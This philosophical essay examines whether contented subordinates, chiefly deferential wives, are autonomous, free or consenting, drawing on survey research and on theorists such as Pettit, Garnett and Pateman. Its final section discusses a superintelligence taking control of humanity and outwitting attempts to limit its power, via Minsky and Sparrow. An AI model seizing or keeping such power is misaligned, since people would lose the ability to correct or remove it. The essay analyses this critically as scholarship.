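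A Chinese respondent might, for example, have said that she had "some" say and the silent man had "a lot". Fear does not explain this very well, because if she had only wanted to please the authorities, she could have given herself the highest rating. She seems more likely to have meant less by these words than a Mexican would, which is close to what Sen suspected of people who have learned to expect little. But she also knew that she had less influence than a man who had almost none, so her view of her position seems to have been quite accurate even though her standard had adapted.

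This method assumes that respondents in both countries understand the stories in the same way, and that each respondent judges herself by the same standard as the people in them. Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues (2011) tested both assumptions using answers from older people in England to questions about physical and mental functioning. They rejected both, although a weaker test gave more support to the second assumption for mental functioning. The result for China and Mexico also concerns influence rather than contentment, and a person can know that she has no say without minding.

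### What a yes means in Bangladesh

Surveys in poor countries often ask women whether a husband is justified in beating his wife for reasons such as burning the food or going out without telling him, and large numbers say yes. Baber suspected that many of these women were describing local rules rather than their own views, and interviews in Bangladesh give her some support.

Sidney Schuler and Farzana Islam (2008) compared how women in rural Bangladesh answered survey questions about wife beating with what they said in longer, open conversations. Many women who accepted beatings in the survey described the violence in conversation as wrong or excessive, or as something a wife has to put up with because she has nowhere else to go. In later work, Schuler and other colleagues asked women how they had understood the survey questions. Some had given the community's view, some had given their own,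 and some had switched between the two.

This favours hidden discontent over adaptation, at least for the women who changed their answers. But the studies were small and came from one country, so we cannot infer from them what share of women who say yes mean it. The long conversations may also have influenced the answers, since a woman who notices that an educated interviewer disapproves of wife-beating may decide to disapprove of it too. And some women in such interviews think that a beating can be deserved but that most husbands beat their wives for too little reason. Like the wives Mill compared to de Montfort's commons, they dispute when a husband may use his power but accept that he should have it.

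One way to reduce the pressure is to ask women only how many statements on a list they agree with, so that nobody can work out which ones. Suppose a researcher gives 500 women a list of four harmless statements, and another 500 the same list plus a fifth, that a husband may beat a disobedient wife. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 40 percent of the women in the second group accept the fifth. If 65 percent of similar women say they accept it when she asks them directly, roughly 25 percent are probably giving the answer they think they should. This technique can detect women who hide their views but not women whose views have adapted, since a woman who has been successfully trained to accept the fifth statement will include it in her count.

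### Dissent out of sight

Nussbaum acknowledges that what women say in front of their oppressors is often very different from what they say to people they trust, or what they do in secret. She cites the economist Bina Agarwal, who collected evidence of everyday resistance by women in South Asia, and the political scientist James Scott, who studied poor farmers in Malaysia.

Scott lived in a Malaysian rice-growing village while combine harvesters were taking work away from the poor. He found hardly any open revolt. The poor were polite to the rich in public, but among themselves they called the rich mean, and some deliberately worked slowly or stole rice. Scott argued that the powerful tend to see a performance that subordinates have good reasons to put on and their superiors have good reasons to believe. In later work he distinguished the claim that subordinates believe their position is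 just from the claim that they only believe it is unavoidable. He was very doubtful about the first and somewhat less doubtful about the second.

Agarwal similarly thought that the wives who ate in secret obeyed in public because they lacked alternatives, not because they failed to see their own interests. Sen had considered this possibility, remarking that people easily underestimate the importance of threats within a household because these are often implicit and mixed with love and concern. A visitor who sees an affectionate couple may not know what the wife expects to happen if she refuses her husband.

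Secret behaviour is better evidence than conversation in one respect, since a woman who hides food is not trying to impress an interviewer. But it is limited evidence of her opinions. A wife who eats in secret wants more to eat, but she may also think she is doing wrong, as a dieter might. Similarly, a farm labourer who steals rice from a landlord may object to being poor without objecting to landlords. Agarwal and Scott are more convincing when the secret acts are accompanied by secret talk in which people give reasons and blame somebody.

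Researchers also risk finding dissent everywhere if they count even perfect obedience as a performance. Scott and Agarwal avoid this as long as they point to particular acts. Their evidence shows that some compliant people see their situation clearly, but not that most do, partly because researchers looking for resistance are more likely to write about the villages where they find it.

### Bans that people expect to last

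The evidence so far concerns people who have lived under constraints for years. Imposing a new restriction is an easier way to test whether wants adjust at all. Elster thought that people sometimes turn against what they can't have and sometimes want it more, but he could not say which to expect.

Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons (2012) found that people's attitudes to a restriction depend on whether they think they can escape it. In two experiments, they told participants about restrictions on drivers, such as a lower speed limit in cities. Some participants read that the restriction was certain to come into force, and others that there was a small chance it would not. A third group served as a comparison. Compared with this group, participants who thought the restriction was certain viewed it more favourably and attached less value to the freedom they were about to lose,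 while those who thought there was a chance of escape viewed it less favourably and valued the freedom more.

The result supports Elster's idea that people adapt without anyone training them to. Nobody had spent years teaching the participants that good drivers go slowly. They also had no reason to fear the experimenters, so they were less likely to be hiding their real opinions. The result also suggests one reason why a ruler's subjects may become more discontented when he shows signs of weakness, even if he treats them no worse. By the same reasoning, the ruler who took away the grapes would probably face less discontent if he banned them permanently than if he promised to review the ban next year.

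However, a slower drive through town is a small loss, and the participants gave their opinions shortly after reading about it. The experiments therefore do not show whether their wants had changed permanently. They may only have been making themselves feel better for a short time.

Laurin (2018) studied the question outside the laboratory by surveying people in the days just before and just after three changes took effect: a ban on selling plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a ban on smoking in certain public places in Ontario, and the inauguration of Donald Trump. In all three cases, people rationalized the new state of affairs more once it had begun. They already knew the change was coming, so news of it cannot explain the shift. What seems to matter is that the change had actually become part of their lives.

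The smokers in Ontario changed their memories as well as their opinions: after the ban, they recalled having done less of their smoking in the forbidden places than smokers had reported just before it. This is a problem for Mill, who wanted to rely on people who had tried both of the lives being compared. A woman who has lived in seclusion and in freedom has more experience than one who has lived only in seclusion, but she is not quite the impartial judge he needed if her memory of the old life has adjusted to suit the new one.

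Laurin's studies cover days, and none of the three changes put anyone under the power of a husband or a master. They provide good evidence that people can start adapting quickly, but hardly any about how far adaptation goes when the loss is serious. It would take far more adapting to find something good to say about going hungry than about a ban on plastic bottles.

Other research shows people adapting to what they have rather than to what they lack. In the *endowment effect*, people value an object more when they own it than when they could buy it. Nussbaum describes how the legal theorist Cass Sunstein applies this effect to law. Sunstein argues that laws decide who starts out with what, and so help create the preferences that people later cite to defend those laws.

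The endowment effect weakens one argument for Nussbaum's list of central capabilities. She expects that people who have acquired these capabilities will not want to give them up. But people are reluctant to give up most things they have, so a woman's refusal to part with her vote does not by itself show that having it is good for her. Suppose that having something makes people 20 percentage points more likely to favour it. If opinion on a reform would otherwise be evenly split, 70 percent of people will oppose it before it happens and 70 percent will support it afterwards. It therefore matters whether free women are more attached to their freedom than secluded women are to their seclusion.

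### Whether the worst-off defend the system most

John Jost and colleagues made a bolder claim than Elster's when they proposed that people at the bottom of a society may defend it more than people at the top do. They reasoned that a poor person who thinks the system is unfair has to live with the discomfort of being treated unfairly, and can relieve it by deciding that the system is fair. A rich person doesn't have this discomfort, and so lacks this reason to defend the system.

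Mark Brandt (2013) tested this by asking whether people of lower status, by measures such as income and education, had more trust in their government and institutions. He used American election studies, American social surveys and the international World Values Survey, which together included about 150,000 people. On average, people of lower status usually had less trust, or about the same. Brandt also found little sign of the effect where inequality was greater or civil liberties were different, as the theory might lead one to expect.

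Brandt's surveys count strongly against the idea that being badly off generally makes people more loyal, but they are less damaging to Elster or Sen. Some of Sen's examples are of deprived groups who complained less than better-off ones, but his general argument requires only that deprived people are more satisfied than they would have been if they had not adapted, and they could still be less satisfied than the privileged. For example, 70 percent of the rich and 55 percent of the poor might approve of the system. If only 30 percent of the poor would have approved had they judged it by how it treated them, then 25 percent of the poor have adapted, even though the poor still approve less than the rich. The surveys cannot measure what the poor would have thought if they had not adapted.

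Trust in a government also differs from contentment with a husband. In most of the countries where pollsters work, citizens can criticize politicians at little risk, and they do not live with them. Mill thought the closeness between wives and husbands was what made women's subjection so hard to resist. Brandt's results therefore leave open whether people adapt more when the person with power over them is someone they love and see every day.

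### When other lives come into view

If contentment depends on having no other life to compare with one's own, seeing examples of other lives should disturb it. The economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster (2009) looked for such an effect in rural India, where cable television was spreading. Popular programmes showed city women who had more schooling and fewer children than most village women and often worked outside the home. Jensen and Oster followed the same people for three years and compared changes in villages that got cable during that time with changes in villages that did not.

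Women whose villages got cable television became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife and less likely to prefer sons. They also reported more say in household decisions and had fewer children. Jensen and Oster argued from earlier trends that attitudes in these villages had not been diverging from those in other villages before cable arrived.

Companies did not choose at random which villages got television, so something else, such as a better road, might have arrived at about the same time. Women could also have learned from television what city people think one ought to say about wife-beating, and changed their answers without changing their opinions. The fall in births is harder to explain this way because it reflects a change in behavior. But women might have wanted fewer children all along and learned from television that they could insist.

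Vegard Iversen and Richard Palmer-Jones later reanalysed the data. They largely reproduced the published results, but they criticized how Jensen and Oster had combined women's answers into overall scores and thought the conclusions about women's empowerment were less secure than they seemed. Combined scores can hide important changes. A woman who no longer needs permission to go to the market but has lost her say over large purchases might get the same score as before. Using the study to show that preferences adapt therefore requires knowing which answers changed.

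If the effect is real, it took only a year or two, which is faster than one would expect if girls' upbringing had fixed their attitudes for life. That fits Elster better than Mill. It also fits Baber, who would say that the women had learned something about what was available. Television changed what the women saw but not their legal rights or incomes, so it is hard to argue that they had been hiding their opinions until it was safe to voice them. The study gives some support to real adaptation, or at least to acceptance that depended on seeing no alternative. However, an average can fall sharply even if the most devoted wives do not change at all.

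Nussbaum gives a smaller example of the same kind. The women she met in Andhra Pradesh were severely malnourished and lacked reliable clean water, but before a government programme reached them they apparently didn't regard themselves as malnourished or their surroundings as unhealthy. Afterwards they protected their food from flies, washed more often and demanded a health visitor. When she asked what had changed most, they answered, as if in chorus, that they were cleaner now. Their answer is not ideal evidence, since a woman who disagreed would have had to say so in front of her neighbours. Their changed behaviour is more persuasive. If they had already known that flies spoil food, they could have covered it without upsetting anybody, so they seem not to have known. However, learning about hygiene need not change a woman's idea of what she deserves.

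She also quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor in Ahmedabad who made videos for other poor women. Datania said that when women see someone like themselves working in health care, they gain confidence that they could learn it too. On her description, these women already know that a different life would be better, but they need to believe that it is open to them. Scott would see this as the milder kind of acceptance, in which people think their situation is unavoidable. It is easier to undo than a belief that the situation is just.

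People who have changed can tell us whether they were content before. Nussbaum quotes an example from a story by Rabindranath Tagore, in which a wife writes to her husband about a doctor who was upset by the dirty women's quarters and assumed that they caused constant pain. She writes that it had rarely occurred to her that she was living in pain or deprivation. If a real woman wrote such a letter, it would be evidence of real adaptation, because by then she would have had no reason to flatter her husband. But the smokers in Ontario misremembered the recent past after a few days. A woman looking back on twenty years of marriage may also make her past fit what she now believes, forgetting either that she was happy or that she complained.

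None of these studies followed people long enough to show how long contentment lasts when nothing disturbs it. Jensen and Oster's study, among the longest, covered three years and began when television was already on its way. Attitudes that change within two years of television's arrival may have lasted for generations without it. To find out what sustains these attitudes, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, giving some villages the programmes and others land or wages, and return often enough to see whether the women who changed their minds changed them again.

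## Whether a contented subordinate can be free or have consented

Nobody knows how many contented subordinates are sincere, but some surely are. Thomas Hill invented the Deferential Wife as an example of one who is. She arranges her whole life to suit her husband, and she is glad and proud to do so. She is happy, but she does not serve him in order to become happy or to win concessions from him.

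In *Servility and self-respect*, first published in 1973, Hill was puzzled that there seems to be something morally wrong with such a woman, even though nobody has a right to complain if she sacrifices only her own interests. His answer, as he later summarized it in *Self-respect reconsidered*, is that a servile person fails to appreciate her equal basic rights, either because she does not know she has them or because she values them too little. Stark (1997) reports in *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself* that Hill regards this failure as a violation of the servile person's duty to herself.

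He may be right, but a person can freely neglect her duties to herself, as a gifted pianist does if she never practises. To find out whether the wife is free, we would need to know how she came by her values, how she would defend them, what her husband could do if she disobeyed him, and whether she ever gave him permission to direct her life.

### Whether her will is her own

On *procedural* theories of autonomy, whether a person is autonomous depends on how she arrived at her values, not on what those values are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two that feminists often discuss, one of them Marilyn Friedman's. Friedman holds that a woman acts autonomously if she acts on wants that she has reflected on and endorsed, and that express what she really cares about. Friedman applies this even to a woman who stays with a violent husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage.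 The woman may realize that staying will reduce her autonomy and still think the marriage matters more. Friedman considers her less autonomous than a woman who rejects such beliefs, but still autonomous enough to meet the standard. The Deferential Wife would also meet it if she has thought about her marriage and wholeheartedly approves of it.

John Christman adds a test of how the person acquired the desire. A hypnotist could give someone both a desire and wholehearted approval of it, so present approval cannot be enough. Christman asks whether the person would reject the desire, or feel alienated from it, if she thought about where it came from. The hypnotist's victim presumably would, but the Deferential Wife might not. If told that she defers because her mother taught her to, she may answer that her mother was a sensible woman. The philosopher Paul Benson objects that people are least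 likely to resist their most deeply ingrained norms, even when they know how they learned them. Christman's test, like Bruckner's test of reflective endorsement, therefore counts as autonomous some of the people whose autonomy is most in doubt.

Proceduralists accept this because they do not want a theory of autonomy to dictate how people should live. On their view, a nun and a devoted mother can both be autonomous, and nobody can dismiss a woman's choice as not really hers just because they dislike it. Diana Meyers shares this aim but treats autonomy as a set of skills, including introspection and imagination, which a girl's upbringing can stunt. She thinks this upbringing often leaves women able to decide well in particular situations but less able to decide the direction of their lives. The Deferential Wife, for example, may be very good at planning a dinner for twelve without ever having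 considered whether to marry.

### Answering for oneself

Andrea Westlund thinks the wife's autonomy depends on how she responds to criticism. On her view, an autonomous person holds herself answerable for the commitments she acts on, so she feels she owes a reply to someone who fairly challenges them. Suppose a friend asks the wife why her own career always comes second. If she says that a family needs one person who puts it first, and listens to the friend's objections, she is autonomous even if she loses the argument. But she might treat the question as one for her husband and only be able to report what he thinks. Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, holds that deference this deep undermines autonomy. Two women in the same strict religious community can therefore live identical lives even though only one of them is autonomous.

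Christman asked why the critic in Westlund's test has to be a person. If the point is to make sure a woman has thought her values through, a cleverly programmed machine could ask her the same questions. He suggested that a woman who fails the test lacks the ability to weigh reasons properly. Westlund replied that a deeply deferential woman may be perfectly able to examine objections and construct arguments, but she does not expect herself to do so.

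Natalie Stoljar raised the more practical difficulty that people learn to answer for themselves through schooling and open debate, so a girl who gets neither may never learn. Others may be willing to answer but never meet anyone who asks. Westlund accepts that a woman whom nobody has challenged can still be autonomous if she would respond to a challenge, and points out that most people hold some values nobody has questioned. But an observer then cannot tell whether a sheltered wife is autonomous until he challenges her. *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription* (Lee 2022) also draws on dialogue to deal with cases in which a woman's own sense of her autonomy conflicts with an outsider's judgement.

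Benson (2011), in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, thinks Westlund has left out a step, because a woman has to regard herself as competent and worthy to answer before she can hold herself answerable. In an earlier article he described an excitable, imaginative woman whose physician husband treats her as mentally unstable. Because she trusts him and the medical science of her day, she comes to doubt her own judgement. Her reasoning is as good as ever, but Benson thinks she has lost autonomy along with her sense of her own worth.

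This is harder to say of Hill's wife, who is proud of herself. Westlund observes that such a woman lacks self-worth in one sense, since she puts her own interests second, but has it in another, since she believes she has a proper role and plays it well.

### Whether a false belief makes her less autonomous

*Substantive* theories let the content of a woman's values count against her autonomy. Ann Cudd argues that oppression can deform people's desires, so that they come to want what oppresses them and turn away from things they would otherwise want and even need. Anita Superson similarly thinks that deformed desires arise in people whose autonomy is already damaged. In her early work, Stoljar argued that a preference based on false and oppressive norms is not autonomous, however carefully the woman has reflected on it. Benson's early theory was milder, requiring only that a person be able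 to recognize suitable standards and apply them to her conduct. But a woman who has absorbed a false view of women's worth may be unable to do this.

All four would probably deny that the Deferential Wife is autonomous, at least if she believes that her husband matters more than she does. Susan Babbitt adds that more information would not help, because servility defines who the wife is, and she would choose it even if she knew every relevant fact and could vividly imagine the alternatives. Babbitt thinks she would first have to undergo something like a conversion.

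But having false values seems different from failing to govern oneself. A country can govern itself badly without anyone else governing it, and Garnett argues in *Ghost-Written Lives* that substantive theorists have not explained why the same isn't true of a person. He also thinks that people can identify with almost anything, including obedience, so proceduralists cannot justify the widespread feeling that the wife is less than fully autonomous.

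His solution is to ask whether anyone else rules her. The Deferential Wife treats the mere fact that her husband wants something as a strong reason to do it, whatever it is. A robber's victim is in a similar position. She has a strong reason to hand over her purse if he asks for it, and an equally strong reason to stand on one leg if he asks for that. Nobody threatens the wife, but she lets her husband's will determine her actions in much the same way.

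Taking advice is different from complete deference. Suppose a patient discovers that her doctor has a grudge against her and has recommended a medicine that will harm her. If she still trusts the doctor's expertise, she will take the medicine the doctor privately thinks is best for her, not the one the doctor wants her to take. Love is different too. Garnett describes a Doting Wife who puts her husband's interests far above her own but refuses to help him smoke. If he does not care for her in return, he exploits her, but Garnett does not think she loses any autonomy. He points out that two people can dote on each other but cannot both defer completely, because each would be waiting to find out what the other wanted.

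Garnett concludes that the wife has autonomously chosen a less autonomous life, like a woman who volunteers for the army and then has to obey orders. He compares her to a man who gives up his dream of being an architect and takes over the family farm because his father wants him to. The man is the author of his life only in the way a ghost-writer is the author of someone else's story, because he chose to obey his father, who chose the career.

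This explains why people find it so hard to say whether the Deferential Wife is autonomous. It is less clear that her husband rules her, since she could start ignoring his wishes tomorrow, whereas the army shoots deserters. Garnett can answer that a novelist who follows somebody else's plot is less fully the author of her book, even if she could drop the plot at any time. That seems right about authorship, but it is odd to say that a man rules his wife when his only power over her is power she keeps choosing to give him.

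### Control over one's life

Marina Oshana thinks a person is autonomous only if she actually has the power to direct the important parts of her life. She says the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy because she is subservient, not because she wants to be subservient. Oshana's clearest example is a woman under the Taliban who may not support herself or travel without a male relative's permission, and has no custody of her children. Even if she approves of all these rules, her life goes as she wishes only because other people allow it. Conversely, a newly released prisoner can be autonomous even if he would like to go back to prison.

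Oshana considers a housewife who could leave her husband more autonomous than one who could not, even if the two have exactly the same thoughts. The difference can be established from the divorce laws and who owns the house, without knowing what either woman thinks. In *Answerability*, Stoljar argues that being able to answer for oneself may make a person morally responsible but is not enough to make her autonomous. Oshana's theory also addresses this concern, since a wife may have an excellent reply to every critic and still need her husband's permission to visit her sister.

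In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) objects to theories like Oshana's, which count good social conditions as part of autonomy itself. Some philosophers regard a black woman who joins a movement against racism as a model of autonomy. On the theories Khader criticizes, however, her need to resist is evidence that she lacks autonomy, and the people she is resisting are more autonomous than she is.

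Autonomy is the usual reason for letting people make their own decisions. If all oppressed people have less of it, that reason applies less strongly to them than to their oppressors. An official might claim to increase a woman's autonomy by forcing opportunities on her. Khader says that some people already read the theories this way, and infer that they need not respect the choices of women who have few options.

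Khader does not think these theories give oppressed people good advice either. She imagines Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, who straightens her hair and tries to seem agreeable because her colleagues would otherwise think her aggressive. If autonomy means using the opportunities that lead to success in her firm, Lydia should keep conforming, but this strengthens the expectations that harm her. If it means acting as an equal, she should stop conforming, but she may then lose her best cases.

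Oshana replies that bad conditions, not definitions, take away people's control. But she accepts that strong paternalism is sometimes justified to preserve a person's autonomy, which worries Khader. Stoljar says her theory calls only for giving women opportunities, not for making women use them. Khader answers that some opportunities are easiest to provide by force. For instance, the best way to give people the opportunity not to catch rubella is to make everyone get vaccinated.

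James Rocha offers a better reply in defending substantive theories against a similar charge. He suggests that we owe people respect because they are capable of autonomy, whether or not they have achieved it. A woman who has absorbed sexist values can still change them, and coercing or brainwashing her would not make her autonomous. The same principle would protect Oshana's contented housewife and Khader's activist. In a related proposal, Catriona Mackenzie divides autonomy into the opportunity to direct one's life, the skills to do so, and the sense that one has the authority to do so. Khader thinks that once theorists separate these, they have no reason to call opportunity a part of autonomy.

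Khader seems to be right that "autonomy" should not describe both a woman's mind and her circumstances, because people will then hear a complaint about her circumstances as a doubt about her mind. But Oshana is right that the activist lacks control over her life, and the activist herself would agree. It is clearer to call her autonomous but unfree.

### Flattering the doorkeeper

Berlin was partly correcting himself when he objected that a ruler could "free" people by changing what they want. His 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* compared people who free themselves by giving up desires to a man who gets rid of a leg wound by cutting off the leg, but it also described freedom as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants. When critics pointed out the inconsistency, he dropped that description and held that freedom depends on which doors are open to a person, including those she has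 no wish to go through.

On this view, the wife's contentment does not make her any freer. If her husband would stop her from taking a job, she is not free to take one, even if she never tries.

In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), Philip Pettit argues that Berlin should have gone further. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A prisoner cannot make himself free by learning to like his cell.
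2. So a person is free to choose between two doors only if both are open, whichever she prefers.
3. Now suppose that a doorkeeper can lock either door, and that she persuades him to leave both open by flattering him.
4. If she could not free herself by adapting to the locked door, she cannot free herself by ingratiating herself with the man who holds the key.
5. So she is free only if the doors stay open whatever she wants and whatever he wants.

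On Pettit's account, a contented slave is not free. A slave who wins her master's favour may do as she likes all day, but only with his permission. It makes no difference whether she charmed him, whether he was kind to begin with, or whether she minds. Pettit's favourite example is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose doting husband lets her do almost anything she wants. Pettit says she is not free, because the law of the time would let her husband stop her.

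Berlin could answer that the two cases differ. The prisoner who learns to like his cell is still behind a locked door, whereas flattery gets the door open, which changes a person's options as well as his attitude. Pettit needs the further claim that a door which opens only with another person's permission is not properly open, which his critics deny.

### A master who is unlikely to interfere

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer measure freedom by what a person could actually do, counting combinations of actions as well as single ones. A slave who has to flatter her master before she goes to market is free to flatter him and go, but not to go without flattering him. The more grovelling he requires, the more combinations she loses. Carter and Kramer can therefore agree with Pettit that most slaves of kind masters are very unfree, without saying that a master's power reduces a slave's freedom even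 if he would never use it.

Republican theorists disagree with Kramer about whether people are free under a master who demands nothing and would almost certainly never interfere. Kramer imagines a giant who is strong and clever enough to subdue a whole community, but who hates the idea and prefers to live alone in a cave. He thinks the giant's neighbours lose little or no freedom just because the giant could enslave them.

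The three ways of measuring freedom give different results for a woman who wants to do only three of the ten things that matter in her society. Suppose she could have one of three husbands. The first has no power to stop her from doing any of the ten things. The second has the power but is so easy-going that there is only a 2 percent chance he would stop her from doing any given one. The third would certainly stop her from doing the seven she does not want to do.

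| | Things she wants to do and can | Things she could expect to do if she tried | Things her husband has no power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband with no power | 3 of 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Easy-going husband with power | 3 of 3 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Strict husband with power | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |

If we measure her freedom by her desires, she is completely free with all three husbands. On Carter and Kramer's measure, which the middle column greatly simplifies, she is almost as free with the easy-going husband as with the powerless one. A republican would count her as free only with the powerless husband.

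Carter and Kramer seem right that a wife has more freedom if her powerful husband is easy-going than if he is strict, and Pettit needs some way to say so. But Carter and Kramer's measure is hard to apply when the wife is contented. The strict husband never has to forbid anything, because his wife never wants to do anything he would forbid, so neither she nor a visitor can tell from his behaviour whether he is strict or easy-going.

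Small risks also add up. If an easy-going husband has a 2 percent chance of turning strict each year, he has a 45 percent chance of doing so at some point in a thirty-year marriage. A wife who has never learned to manage without his goodwill would be badly placed if he did. Carter and Kramer can account for this risk, since they can count a person's options over a lifetime. Kramer's giant would still be an exception, but few people with power pose as little risk as he does.

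Pettit's theory also has a gap. A Deferential Wife today may have her own income, a share of the house and an easy divorce. Her husband then has little power to interfere with her, and as Garnett points out, republicans like Pettit would have no complaint about her freedom, although she does everything he wants. Pettit does discuss people who hand over control, such as a man who drinks too much, gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. The friend does not dominate him by refusing to return it sooner, because the man set the terms. The Deferential Wife has given up much more control, but she too can ask for it back.

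### Giving permission

Defenders of a contented subordinate's position often appeal to consent, because power that the subordinate can take back looks very different from power that someone else simply has. But consent has to be an act, as Simmons argued, so approving of an arrangement is not enough. If nobody asked a patient about removing his appendix, he has not consented to it, even if he would be delighted to wake up without it. He could also consent to the operation while dreading it.

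Philosophers and lawyers usually say that a person's agreement counts as consent only if:

1. she knows what she is agreeing to,
2. she is competent to decide,
3. she has an acceptable alternative, and
4. she can withdraw.

Contentment is not on the list, and cannot make up for a missing item.

A bride in 1850 might easily fail the first condition, since girls often knew little about sex or property law. The Deferential Wife's competence is harder to judge. Garnett imagines her telling staff at a euthanasia clinic that she has come mainly because her husband wants her to, or answering "ask my husband" when invited to join a complicated medical study. Most doctors would hesitate, but it would be insulting to conclude that she isn't competent to sign a lease. Her deference seems to matter more when she has more to lose.

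The third condition needs care. Someone with cancer may have to choose between an operation and death, but nobody thinks her consent is worthless, because the surgeon did not cause the cancer and is offering to treat it. If he had poisoned her first, her agreement would not excuse him. A Victorian bridegroom falls between these two cases. He had not personally shut women out of the professions, but men as a group had, and he benefited from it. Even if a bride facing what Mill called Hobson's choice consented to marry him, she did not consent to anyone limiting her choices.

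Few Victorian wives had the power to withdraw from their marriages. Under the Divorce Act of 1857, a man could divorce his wife for adultery alone, but a woman had to prove adultery and a further offence, such as cruelty or desertion. A contented wife might never notice this restriction if she had no wish to leave.

### Pateman on saying no

Carole Pateman's central argument in *Women and Consent* (1980) is that if people cannot refuse or withdraw, what others call their consent may be only habit, submission or silent dissent. Her main example is the old rule of English law that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. The seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale justified it by saying that a wife, in marrying, gave consent she could not take back. English judges abolished the rule only in 1991.

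Pateman also argues that courts had often treated unmarried women's refusals as meaning little. She discusses a 1975 case in which a man invited three others to have sex with his wife and told them that her struggles would be a sign of pleasure. The House of Lords upheld the men's convictions, but said that a man who honestly believes a woman consents is not guilty of rape, however unreasonable his belief. If men can hear "no" as "yes", a woman has no way to refuse, and so her "yes" isn't evidence of consent either. *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority* argues more generally that the power to give or refuse permission depends partly on other people recognizing that one has it.

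According to Pateman, this problem has been part of consent theory from the start. Locke and others held that men were naturally free, so only their consent could justify a ruler's authority over them. They also held that wives were naturally subject to their husbands, yet insisted that women consent to marriage. If a wife's subjection is natural, it is hard to see why her consent is needed. Pateman suggests that consent is the wrong basis for a relationship between equals, because it implies a man who proposes and a woman who can only accept or decline.

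The argument about refusal is very strong. The last suggestion is weaker, because each partner can make proposals to the other, and even people who decide everything together need to be able to say no. But it does fit the Deferential Wife, who can legally refuse whatever her husband proposes but never does. When she agrees to move to another city, her agreement reflects only his wish to go, so he doesn't learn whether she wants to. To find out what she thinks, he would have to ask her before she could guess his opinion.

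### What she would have agreed to

A husband who never asked his wife may say that she would have agreed. That is a good argument only when the person can't be asked. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because she would almost certainly want him to, but if she is awake, he has to ask, even if he is sure of the answer.

Ronald Dworkin argued in 1973 that hypothetical agreements do not bind people. In his example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he did not know its value. On Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. A buyer cannot make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday by pointing out that he would have accepted on Monday. Dworkin thought that what people would agree to can still help show that an arrangement is fair, but then their reasons for agreeing justify the arrangement, and the hypothetical agreement adds no further justification.

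The husband's argument is even worse in the case of the Deferential Wife, because she would have agreed to nearly anything he wanted. If her hypothetical consent gave him authority, his wishes would be enough to authorize whatever he did. He could instead ask what she would accept if she were well informed and did not defer to him. The answer might show that the marriage is good for her, but it would concern a very different woman, and his wife would still not have given him permission.

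Later gratitude has the same weakness. Parents often hope that a child will one day thank them for making her practise the piano, and her thanks are some evidence that they were right. But if a husband trains his wife to be grateful for her training, her thanks show only that the training worked.

### Passing one test and failing another

A contented woman can have or lack autonomy, freedom from domination and consent in almost any combination. The table below applies Westlund's test of autonomy and Pettit's account of domination to women who are all content.

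| | Autonomous? | Free from domination? | Has consented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Victorian wife who can defend obedience against any critic | Yes | No | No, since she cannot withdraw |
| A wife today with her own income and an easy divorce, who can only repeat her husband's opinions | No | Yes | Probably, if she is competent |
| A wife who turned down good alternatives for a marriage in which her husband controls everything, and which she can end at a year's notice | Yes | No, for at least a year | Yes |
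| An heiress whose property is managed by trustees she never chose but can dismiss | Yes | Yes | No |

The first column would be different under another theory of autonomy. Oshana would say that the Victorian wife is not autonomous. Friedman might say that the wife who repeats her husband's opinions is autonomous if she has reflected on her deference and it expresses what she most cares about.

The women also need different things. Parliament could free the Victorian wife from her husband's power by changing the law of marriage, though she might go on obeying him as before. The wife who repeats her husband's opinions already has the rights she needs, so no change in the law would help her much. A friend who kept asking what she herself thought might help more.

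## Satisfied populations under benevolent AI control

Pettit holds that a husband who never uses his legal powers still dominates his wife, and the same reasoning should apply to a machine with power over people. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, warned that if computers ever got control, people might never get it back, and that with luck the computers might keep them as pets. Researchers who take this prospect seriously have mostly asked how to make a *superintelligence*, a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, friendly to humans. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people would not be free even if those researchers succeeded.

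### A friendly master

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, a reply in the same journal, *AI & Society*, lays out Sparrow's argument in steps:

1. Freedom is something people should want.
2. Anyone who should want freedom should also want to avoid being dominated.
3. Anyone who should want to avoid being dominated should prefer a world without a friendly superintelligence.
4. So people should prefer a world without a friendly superintelligence.

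The first two premises come from Pettit, and Sparrow concentrates on the third. Pettit calls power over someone arbitrary when its holder can use it without having to follow that person's interests as she judges them. A friendly superintelligence's power sounds like the opposite, so Sparrow considers three ways in which it might not be arbitrary.

A benevolent AI might interfere only for people's own good. Sparrow answers that a dictator who does this is still a dictator, and that his subjects are free only if they could resist him.

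A benevolent superintelligence might ask people what they want and then carry out their instructions, as a civil service does. Sparrow accepts that AI can be useful in this role. But he thinks that government power has to be "hostage to reason", meaning that the government must justify itself to citizens, who must be able to remove it if they are not convinced. Writers on superintelligence usually assume that it could outwit any attempt to limit its power. If so, it would follow people's instructions only as long as it chose to.

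Sparrow argues that people would not be free even if a superintelligence's makers guaranteed that it would never want to harm anyone, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. Its design would have to make it incapable of acting against them, and he doubts that anyone could build such limits into one. Permanently fixing its motives would also be dangerous if its idea of people's interests turned out to differ from theirs.

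This last reply is the least secure, and Sparrow admits that the case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. People living under a machine that will never want to hurt anyone could not feel any difference if it were also unable to want to. A republican would do better to ask who chose the design and who can change it. If a few engineers fixed the design decades ago and nobody can now alter it, everyone lives under the engineers' decision, even if it was a kind one.

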